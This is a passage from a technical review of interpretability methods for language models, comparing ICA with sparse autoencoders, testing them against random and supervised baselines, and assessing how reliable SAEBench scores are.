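f⁺ = max(s, 0) and f⁻ = max(−s, 0)

Here s is the component's score. Splitting matters because the benchmark averages each coordinate over a text. If a component scores +3 on one word and −3 on another, its average over the two words is zero, the same as if it had not responded. After the split, both coordinates average 1.5. SAE latents don't have this problem because they are never negative, so the split makes the comparison fairer. However, it doubles the number of ICA coordinates available to the probe, and it again treats the two sides of a component as separate units.

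Dictionary size also affects the comparison with SAEs, because a large SAE may split a concept among more latents than the probe can use. Liu and Han tested this with Matryoshka SAEs, using only the smaller of the nested groups of latents. These scored below ICA, so a smaller dictionary alone doesn't explain ICA's good results. But they tested only one layer of one model, and a small group taken from a larger SAE isn't the same as an SAE trained at that size.

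### Targeted probe perturbation

ICA's best results against SAEs come from targeted probe perturbation (TPP). This test removes the N coordinates most associated with a class and measures whether the probe for that class loses more accuracy than the others. Liu and Han report that ICA outperformed public SAEs on all three models when N was small or medium. Removing a few ICA coordinates had a large effect on the intended probe and a fairly small one on the rest. As N grew, the SAEs came to match ICA and sometimes outperformed it.

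Removing the same number of features, N, takes out a much larger share of ICA's features than of the SAE's. At the layers tested, GPT-2 Small has 768 ICA components, which become 1,536 coordinates after splitting, so removing 500 coordinates takes out about a third of them. The SAE has roughly 30,000 latents or more, so removing 500 takes out less than 2%. Liu and Han attribute ICA's worse performance at N = 500 to this difference, because removing so many coordinates can hardly avoid disturbing other classes.

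Dictionary size can also explain ICA's lead at small N. Suppose ICA has one component for sport, while an SAE has 40 latents for different sports, each equally important and none active on other kinds of news. Removing ten coordinates removes all of ICA's information about sport but only a quarter of the SAE's. ICA gets the higher score even though both methods separate sport from everything else equally well. This advantage is useful to someone who wants to edit a broad topic with a few changes, but it is not evidence that ICA's components are purer.

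Liu and Han ran TPP only on ICA and the public SAEs, not on PCA, ITDA or the small Matryoshka dictionaries. PCA would have been a useful control because its dictionary is also small. If PCA also beat the SAEs at small N, dictionary size would be the likely explanation.

Chanin's audit of SAEBench also found TPP unreliable. Liu and Han acknowledge the audit in a footnote and say they treat TPP as one diagnostic among several, alongside sparse probing, human inspection and the overlap with SAEs. That is reasonable for their general claim that ICA is useful, but the stronger claim that ICA outperforms SAEs rests on TPP alone. TPP is also the study's only test of whether changing a component changes one concept without affecting others. Liu and Han did not run RAVEL, which tests this on the model's own answers.

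### Do the two methods find the same directions?

There would be little reason to run both ICA and SAEs if they found the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity with it. Most components had a moderate match. The table shows the weakest, middle and strongest match among the sampled components of each model.

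| Model | Weakest match | Middle match | Strongest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Some agreement would occur by chance. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09. The weakest match is therefore no better than chance, but the middle one is far better.

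A cosine of 0.43 might mean that an SAE has split a broad factor into narrower ones, that ICA has merged unrelated factors, or that the two methods have found different things. In either of the first two cases, the ICA component could be a sum of several SAE directions. An equal sum of five perpendicular directions, for example, has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of them. Comparing each component with a group of latents instead of a single one would help to distinguish these cases.

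When an ICA component and an SAE latent were a strong or middling match, the latent was also active on the text that gives the component its strongest score, but in the weakest matches it was inactive. On a sentence about depositing a check, ICA components for finance stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while most SAE latents peaked on one or two tokens. This is consistent with SAEs dividing topics more finely than ICA, but the main comparison uses a single sentence.

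The overlap can help check labels. Liu and Han labelled one Gemma component as narrative centred on women, and it closely matches an SAE latent with a public label about encouragement. When they tested the latent on three sentences, its activation was 99.5 for one about a woman with a list of interests, 77.0 for the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 for one about a man with interests such as cars and football. The latent responds to more than encouragement, so its public label is at best incomplete.

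### What ICA cannot do, and what it saves

The main limit on ICA is that it can find at most 2,304 components in a layer of Gemma 2 2B, while public SAEs for the same model have 16,384 latents or more. If the layer represents more than 2,304 factors, ICA must leave some out or merge them. Liu and Han accept this limit and present ICA as a first look at a model, to help researchers decide where a larger SAE is worth training, rather than as a replacement for SAEs.

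*Future projects*, a page on the ICA Lens website, suggests fitting ICA separately to different collections of text and pooling the components. This could reveal factors that are too rare in general text for ICA to find. But an overcomplete pool would again need an extra assumption, such as sparsity, to determine the scores. The page also suggests hybrids of ICA and SAEs, which would make the choice of assumption explicit.

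ICA components are also untested for steering. An edit to a component's score must be mapped back into the model with the inverse of the matrix that computes the scores. When a layer has fewer components than dimensions, that matrix has no true inverse, and the substitute cannot rebuild the parts of the activation that the components miss. The page lists this and comparison against strong steering baselines as future work.

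ICA's main advantage is that it needs much less compute. The table compares ICA on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with a single SAE of 16,384 latents, at the low end of the training range for Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. The last two rows are rough calculations based on the 50 iterations used in the later ICA release.

| | ICA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Activations used for fitting | 1 million | 4 billion |
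| Directions | Up to 2,304 | 16,384 |
| Numbers to store | About 5 million | About 75 million |
| Arithmetic operations for fitting | About 10¹⁵ | About 2 × 10¹⁸ |

By this estimate, fitting ICA takes over a thousand times less computation than training an SAE. According to Liu and Han, Gemma Scope's hundreds of SAEs required about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Those totals cover much more than one layer, though, and researchers can now download the SAEs instead of training their own. The difference in computation therefore matters most for a new model without public SAEs.

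Small SAEs can also take little compute to train. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on up to 50 million activations in under an hour on one GPU. A fairer comparison of efficiency would use the same activations and computing time for ICA and a small SAE, but neither study did this.

Memory may also limit ICA on larger models, because the current software holds all the activations in memory at once. A million activations from Gemma 2 2B take about 9 gigabytes at standard precision. According to *Future projects*, memory becomes limiting for models with 27 billion parameters.

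### Later work

No independent replication of Liu and Han's results seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Liu has released fitted components for a larger model, Qwen 3.5 9B Base, which makes further tests easier. Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey of interpretability covers ICA in less than a page, among the alternatives to SAEs.

Other researchers have revived matrix factorization. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies a variant of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to the layers of a language model that process each token separately. The variant, semi-NMF, requires only the scores to be non-negative, so it also works on activations with negative entries:

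x ≈ As, with every entry of s at least zero

Each Semi-NMF direction describes a group of neurons, and the method favours small groups. Because the scores can't be negative, a direction can only be added to an activation, and it has no negative side that might track a different concept. This avoids the sign problem that complicates labelling and benchmarking ICA components.

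## Do learned decompositions beat random and supervised baselines?

A benchmark score is evidence for a decomposition only if a simpler method can't reach the same score. Researchers use four main kinds of baseline, and each removes or adds one part of the method being tested.

| Baseline | What changes | What follows if it scores as well as the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | No decomposition | The score doesn't require new directions |
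| Random directions | The decomposition learns nothing | The score doesn't require learned directions |
| Untrained network | The network learns nothing | The score doesn't depend on what the network learned |
| Supervised method | Labels guide the search | The SAE found about as much as labels could |

One baseline uses random directions in a trained network, and another fits the decomposition to an untrained network. Comparing with a supervised method also shows how large an improvement is. If neurons score 0.65, an SAE 0.72 and a supervised method 0.95, the SAE has closed about a quarter of the gap between neurons and the supervised method.

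### A test with 3,200 known factors

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* first tested SAEs on synthetic 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 independent factors, each with a random direction. About 20 factors were active at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, an advantage that nobody has with a real network. The paper then checked for latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those of the true factors.

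In the more realistic version of the test, the most common factors were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 300,000. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the factors, while TopK recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so reconstruction quality did not reflect the difference in recovery.

The difference was even larger when all factors were equally common, with TopK recovering 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovering 3 out of 3,200. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of inputs. The team suggests that the stricter limit allows fewer wrong solutions that reconstruct well. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated factors. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true factor and its closest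 latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

The 7–9% figure weights rare and common factors equally. The SAEs recovered mostly common factors, and given the frequencies in the test, the most common 8% account for about 55% of all occurrences. The test data were also crowded, with one active factor for every five dimensions. When the same team trained SAEs on a real language model, a typical setting was one active latent for every 14 dimensions. Real factors may therefore be easier to separate, but they are also correlated, and their number is unknown.

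### Three partly frozen SAEs

The team next measured how well SAEs score on a real language model when part of them stays random. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three baselines:

1. **Frozen decoder.** The directions that rebuild the activation are random and never change. The encoder trains as usual.
2. **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains as usual.
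3. **Frozen encoder.** The weights that compute the latent activations are random and never change. Training adjusts only the thresholds for activation and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version was motivated by an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, yet most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their initial values.

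The paper's main claim is that the baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, against 0.90 for the SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test). But no single baseline achieved all three scores, since the interpretation and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. The table shows the other results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds.

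| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Partly frozen TopK SAEs were also competitive on this layer, so TopK, which had succeeded on synthetic data, showed no clear lead on a real model.

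### Is a partly frozen SAE a weak null test?

A null test should remove the thing whose effect it is meant to measure. Each of these baselines keeps part of what was learned, and some keep the part that a given benchmark uses.

Sparse probing and automated interpretation use only a latent's activations, which depend on the encoder. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so the frozen decoder's probing score of 0.69 doesn't show that random latents predict concepts well. The frozen encoder is a better random baseline for these two tests, and it did worse. It scored 0.64 on probing, where chance is 0.50, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretation.

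For the frozen decoder in the table, the team drew random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions already tended to align with those in which activations vary most. When the team drew directions uniformly instead, the probing score fell to 0.67 and the variance explained fell to 0.43.

The soft-frozen decoder can learn more than its name suggests. A direction v of length one that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point r has the form

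v = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u can be any direction perpendicular to r. If a concept's direction is perpendicular to r, the latent can turn towards it until their cosine is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this is a large change. The team calculates that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a perfect match, but not a partial match that is strong enough to be useful.

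Letting the decoder directions move appears to improve editing. With fixed, uniformly random directions, the editing score was 0.56, not far above the 0.5 or so for changing nothing. The score was 0.68 when each direction could move as far as a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its starting direction, and 0.73 when the limit was 0.8. A small amount of learning in the decoder therefore accounts for most of the soft-frozen SAE's success at editing.

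Trained SAEs also did significantly better than frozen SAEs in 41 of the team's 60 statistical comparisons, even with only three seeds per version. The comparisons covered probing and editing on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. On two of these three layers, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so a baseline could match them while hardly succeeding at the task.

The experiments still support the paper's main conclusion, that a high score on these benchmarks isn't enough to show that an SAE has found the network's factors. They don't show that training is useless, and the team presents the work as a criticism of the metrics rather than of SAEs. A stricter baseline would freeze both the encoder and the decoder and fit only the thresholds. The closest test in the paper is a comparison, by eye, of trained and random SAEs on an image model. Some trained latents represented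 clearer concepts in two of the four layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, kept the SAE training and removed the network's. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

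- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same randomized model, but with the trained token embeddings restored
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token appeared

Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens. The team ran automated interpretation on 100 latents per SAE, with a language model judging whether highlighted tokens activated each latent. The score was the AUC, the chance that the judge ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

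On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The randomized versions' reconstruction measures were also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider on small models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

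The control helps explain the result. In a randomized network, a given word still enters as the same vector every time, so a latent can respond to that word and the judge can easily describe it. When the control removes this consistency, the scores fall sharply. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as expected if latents became more abstract, but stayed low in randomized models because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

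The team considered two explanations for why an SAE finds sparse structure in a random network. The text may already have this structure, and the network may preserve it. If the input is x = As with sparse factors s, a random weight matrix W turns it into Wx = (WA)s, which has new directions but the same factors. Alternatively, random networks may create or strengthen sparse structure. When the team passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could represent the output almost as sparsely as the output from structured data. The team found some support for both explanations and did not decide between them.

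An SAE that finds single-word latents in a random network may be correct, since such a network represents word identity. The problem is an average score that counts a latent for "the word 'after'" as much as one for an abstract concept. The same random-network control would be useful for Liu and Han's ICA labels, because most of them also describe words or surface forms.

### Sparse probing against ordinary classifiers

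Supervised baselines are a harder test for an SAE than random ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained probes on Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes were sparse, using 16 or 128 latents. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

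With many methods and many tasks, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some task by luck. To avoid this, the team simulated how a practitioner would choose a method. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its AUC on new test data, first with only the baselines available and then with SAE probes added. When training data was plentiful, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

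The team expected SAEs to help more in harder conditions, because a short list of meaningful latents should make overfitting less likely. They tried training sets as small as two examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and random flips of up to half the training labels. On average, SAE probes gave no improvement in any of these conditions.

They also did worse on average when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French translations of the texts. It does not activate on the French phrase. A human reader would probably have labelled it "living rooms", which is too broad.

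Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. SAE probes on the last token's latents beat the baselines on 2.2% of data sets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's largest activation anywhere in the text, but the baselines still used only the last token. After the team added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%.

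### Detecting and steering concepts in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with supervised methods at detecting whether a text contains a concept and at steering a model to include the concept in its answer. The comparison covered two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept had its own latent. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, largely written by a language model.

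For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero, as when an answer mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
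| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | Not tested |

Using labels to choose the latent raised the SAE's detection score from 0.70 to 0.92. Most of the gap in detection therefore came from descriptions that didn't fit their latents, not from a lack of suitable latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to name particular words and miss broader ideas. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.91, so the detection task is a weak test of whether a method finds anything more abstract than vocabulary.

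Better selection did not help with steering, where the SAE scored far below prompting. It also scored below the difference between class averages, which is about the simplest supervised direction possible.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They matched SAE latents to user-assigned tags, such as "baseball", on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each site and layer, they kept up to 50 of the best-matching latents that also had a strong effect on the model's output. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but below prompting.

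The two results aren't directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen used simpler concepts, which also improved the prompting scores, and kept only those for which a good latent existed, while AxBench started from a fixed list of descriptions, good or bad. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore show that some SAE latents steer well once labels have identified them, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for every concept a user might want to control.

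### Locating variables in a computation

AxBench tests whether an answer mentions a concept, which is a loose measure of what a direction does. The causal-variable track of *MIB*, whose RAVEL results put SAEs close to PCA, requires a more exact change in the model's answer. One of its tasks uses multiple-choice questions and separates the position of the right answer from its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in one question and second in another that uses different letters. If a method has found the position variable, copying it from the second question into the first should make the model give the letter of the first question's second option.

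Mueller and colleagues also looked for the model's representation of whether a one is carried in two-digit addition. Copying that representation from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table shows the percentage of interventions that had the intended result at each method's best layer. As in the RAVEL version, a trained mask selected the neurons, PCA components and SAE latents, while DAS learned directions from labels.

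| Method | Answer position, simple questions (Gemma 2 2B) | Answer position, science questions (Gemma 2 2B) | Carried one (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 93 | 88 | 65 |
| Neurons | 84 | 80 | 58 |
| PCA | 81 | 81 | 56 |
| SAE | 65 | 70 | 55 |
| Replacing the whole activation | 77 | 74 | 45 |

For answer position, SAE latents did worse than neurons and even worse than replacing the whole activation. DAS did better than neurons, which shows that better directions than the neuron axes exist and that the SAEs didn't find them.

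For the carried 1, however, even DAS had little success on Llama and performed at chance on Gemma. The models may not use such a variable, or they may store it nonlinearly, so a low SAE score on this task is weak evidence against SAEs. DAS isn't an upper limit, though. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team made significant gains on this track with low-dimensional and nonlinear maps.

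### Finding what nobody thought to label

All these supervised comparisons start with a known concept and labelled examples of it. Defenders of unsupervised methods can reply that this is the wrong test, because SAEs and ICA are meant to find concepts that nobody thought to label. Wu and colleagues accept part of this point. Their supervised methods require the concepts to be specified in advance, and they suggest that the two approaches can complement each other.

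Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples of such discoveries. One concerned CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the sentences where it did were ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time. Where the vote and label differed, this single latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did.

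The other discovery was in a data set of human-written and AI-written texts. A latent for punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, which led the team to notice that AI texts ended in a full stop more often, and human texts ended in a space more often. A classifier could therefore do well on this data set without learning anything about how AI writes.

Logistic regression could also reveal both flaws, for example when the team ran the classifier over millions of tokens and looked at where it responded most strongly. But the SAE had already shown them what to look for, which made the flaws easier to find. An SAE also breaks a prediction into several latents that a person can inspect separately, while a single classifier gives only one direction.

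The reply is a good reason not to judge SAEs by classification accuracy alone, but two anecdotes can't establish that SAEs are better at discovery. High interpretability scores can't establish it either, because SAEs on untrained networks also get them. A direct test would be to plant flaws in data sets without telling participants what they are, then count how many flaws they find in the same amount of time with trained SAEs, ICA, partly frozen SAEs and ordinary classifiers.

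## How reliable are the benchmark scores?

In many comparisons between decompositions, the benchmark scores differ by only a few hundredths. Chanin audited SAEBench to find out how large a difference has to be to be meaningful, and whether better SAEs get higher scores. The audit covers automated interpretation, RAVEL, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), spurious correlation removal (SCR), and both the original version of sparse probing and the later one with 113 data sets.

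### Repeating a test on one SAE

All these tests depend partly on chance, for example in which latents they sample or how a probe's training starts. Chanin ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents. Because the SAE was the same each time, all the variation in scores came from the tests. Relative variation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean.

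| Test | Standard deviation | Relative variation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 data sets, five latents | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
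| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

TPP's relative variation is high partly because its mean is close to zero, and the variation was only 6–7% on SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B. But on the Gemma SAE, two TPP scores would have to differ by 0.083 to be distinguishable, almost as much as the mean score of 0.094. RAVEL's Cause and Isolation scores each vary by almost 0.02 between runs, but their average hardly changes, presumably because a run that changes more answers gains about as much on Cause as it loses on Isolation.

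The last column applies to two SAEs with one run each. If one score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation σ√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate, s, of σ, so Chanin uses the t distribution, whose 95% cutoff is 2.78 here instead of the usual 1.96:

minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Published scores often differ by less than the minimum reliable difference. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, using different amounts of data. On automated interpretation, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.703 and the one trained on 500 million scored 0.712. Chanin's repeated runs on a public SAE of that width had a standard deviation of 0.003, which makes the minimum reliable difference about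 0.012, so the gap of 0.009 is no reason to prefer either SAE.

On sparse probing with one latent, the same two SAEs scored 0.756 and 0.805. That gap is well above the minimum of about 0.016, so the SAEs probably differ. But the extra data may not have caused the difference, because retraining either SAE from a new seed could also change its score. At the next sparsity setting, the gap was only 0.017.

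These minimums are rules of thumb, because with five runs the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and the standard deviation also varies up to twofold between SAEs. Averaging three runs per SAE reduces the minimum to about 2.3s by Chanin's formula. The paper gives 1.6s, which is the value for a normal distribution.

### Following SAEs through training

Chanin next trained four deliberately different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents. Each SAE trained on 1.5 billion tokens, and Chanin ran the tests at up to 28 points along the way. Most scores rose during training, but TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more latents. SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

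The fall in scores during training is a warning about the metric, but it doesn't prove that the metric is bad. Chanin takes it as a clear sign of a bad metric, since the metric would rank a half-trained SAE above a finished one. That assumes training improves everything the tests measure, which may not be true. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often did better on absorption. If training also splits a concept among more latents, removing 50 of them would remove less of the concept, and the lower scores would be accurate.

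Researchers more often need to compare SAEs that are nearly alike. To test such comparisons, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants, with three seeds each, that differed only in how many nested groups of latents each training step used. The audit divided the variance of 34 scores into parts due to the variant, the seed, and fluctuation between points in training.

The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of the 34 scores. Pure noise exceeds that level less than once in a thousand simulations. Four are basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever activate. The other three are RAVEL's Disentangle score and the two scores from the 113-data-set version of sparse probing, with one latent and with five. For the original sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the seed for 71%. Someone who trained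 each variant once would mostly be comparing seeds, much as Locatello and colleagues found with VAEs.

Nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, ranked a different variant first for each of the three seeds. If the winners were random, about 13 would be expected to do this. Some of the variants may also be equally good, in which case a good test shouldn't separate them. The tests agreed moderately on how to rank the four very different SAEs (average rank correlation 0.44), but hardly at all on how to rank the similar ones (0.08).

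### SynthSAEBench

To find out whether a higher score means a better SAE, one needs data with known factors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide a generator that adds up known directions to make artificial activations. It has 16,384 factors in 768 dimensions, and each activation takes four steps:

1. Choose which factors are on. The most common has a base rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
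2. Apply a hierarchy. Two thirds of the factors belong to 128 trees, in which a factor can be on only if its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be on.
3. Give each active factor a strength, which in the trees also depends on its parent's strength.
4. Multiply each active factor's direction by its strength, and add the results and a fixed offset.

About 34 factors are on at a time. Each factor's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion factors in Gemma 2 2B would overlap by the same amount. They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has factors.

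The benchmark has two main scores for how well an SAE recovers the factors. F1 treats each latent as a detector for the factor it matches best. It combines precision (how often the factor is on when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the factor is on). The other score is a version of MCC that compares directions:

MCC = (1/m) max_π Σⱼ |wⱼ · d_π(j)|

Here m is the number of latents, wⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j, d_π(j) is the true direction paired with it, and all directions have length one.

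The MCC in the older disentanglement literature instead measures the correlation between coordinate and factor values over a set of examples, so it can differ from the cosine-based MCC. Suppose sentiment lies along (1, 0) and tense along (0.6, 0.8), and a decomposition finds exactly these directions. If it computes each score by projecting the activation onto the corresponding direction, the sentiment score is sentiment + 0.6 × tense. The cosine-based MCC is 1, but if the factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation-based MCC is 1/√1.36, or about 0.86.

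For a fixed set of directions, the cosine-based score doesn't depend on which factors occur together, which avoids one of the main faults of the correlation-based score. But it ignores the encoder, so shuffling the decoder directions among the latents would ruin the SAE without changing the score. Random directions also score about 0.15 on this benchmark, rather than 0.

No SAE recovered the factors perfectly, even though the data fit the linear model exactly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 of any SAE, at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for logistic regression trained on labels. SAEs that choose their latents by matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC. When the directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but recovered the factors worse. Reconstruction error may therefore be among the best scores for telling SAEs apart, but it is a poor measure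 of how well they recover the factors.

### Do the tests track recovery of the factors?

Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's score and the cosine-based MCC. Sparse probing used 1, 4 or 16 latents, while TPP and SCR removed 10, 100 or 500.

| Test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
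|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single factors | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of factors | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP has no correlation with MCC and a correlation of −0.69 with F1 at its standard setting of 10 latents. SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, but it gives worse SAEs higher scores when it removes many latents.

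Chanin also tested SCR on a perfect decomposition, with 4,096 of the true directions and the exact value of each factor. At SCR's standard setting, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One plausible reason is that a perfect decomposition needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, but the test removes ten. The rest must then represent something else, possibly the concept the test is supposed to preserve.

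Sparse probing did best, but its scores saturate near the maximum. With 16 latents and single factors, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 99%, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Some of the benchmark's metrics also cannot detect wrong decoder directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real Gemma 2 2B SAE, and its scores on automated interpretation and both versions of sparse probing did not change, because these metrics use only the latents' activations. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and its TPP and SCR scores fell to about zero. TPP and SCR can therefore distinguish a working SAE from a badly broken one, even though they are poor at ranking working SAEs.

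### Which scores pass?

Chanin recommends reporting the reconstruction measures, both versions of sparse probing, RAVEL's Disentangle score and automated interpretation, and avoiding TPP, SCR and RAVEL's separate Cause and Isolation scores. The 113-data-set version of sparse probing is the most reliable.

For some of these benchmarks, a "pass" is fairly weak evidence of reliability. RAVEL and automated interpretation need real language, so they couldn't be tested on the synthetic data, and we don't know whether they track recovery of the factors. The tests during training used one language model, and the four very different SAEs had only one seed each. SynthSAEBench also assumes that every factor has a linear direction. When Chanin changed how often its factors were on or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though with only five trained SAEs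 per version.

The audit includes no ICA components, but it weakens the case that ICA beats SAEs. That case relies on TPP scores with few coordinates removed, the setting where TPP was least informative about SAEs. Liu and Han's finding that ICA is competitive on sparse probing relies on a better test. But if ICA scores are about as noisy as SAE scores, a gap of less than about 0.035 when probing with one coordinate could be chance.

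### Do two training runs find the same latents?

An SAE can score well on a reliable test and still contain latents that wouldn't appear in another training run. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a latent is one of the network's own factors.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of them, and two trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Across nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had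 no match in any of the other eight.

A latent can have a good interpretability score without being shared between SAEs. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

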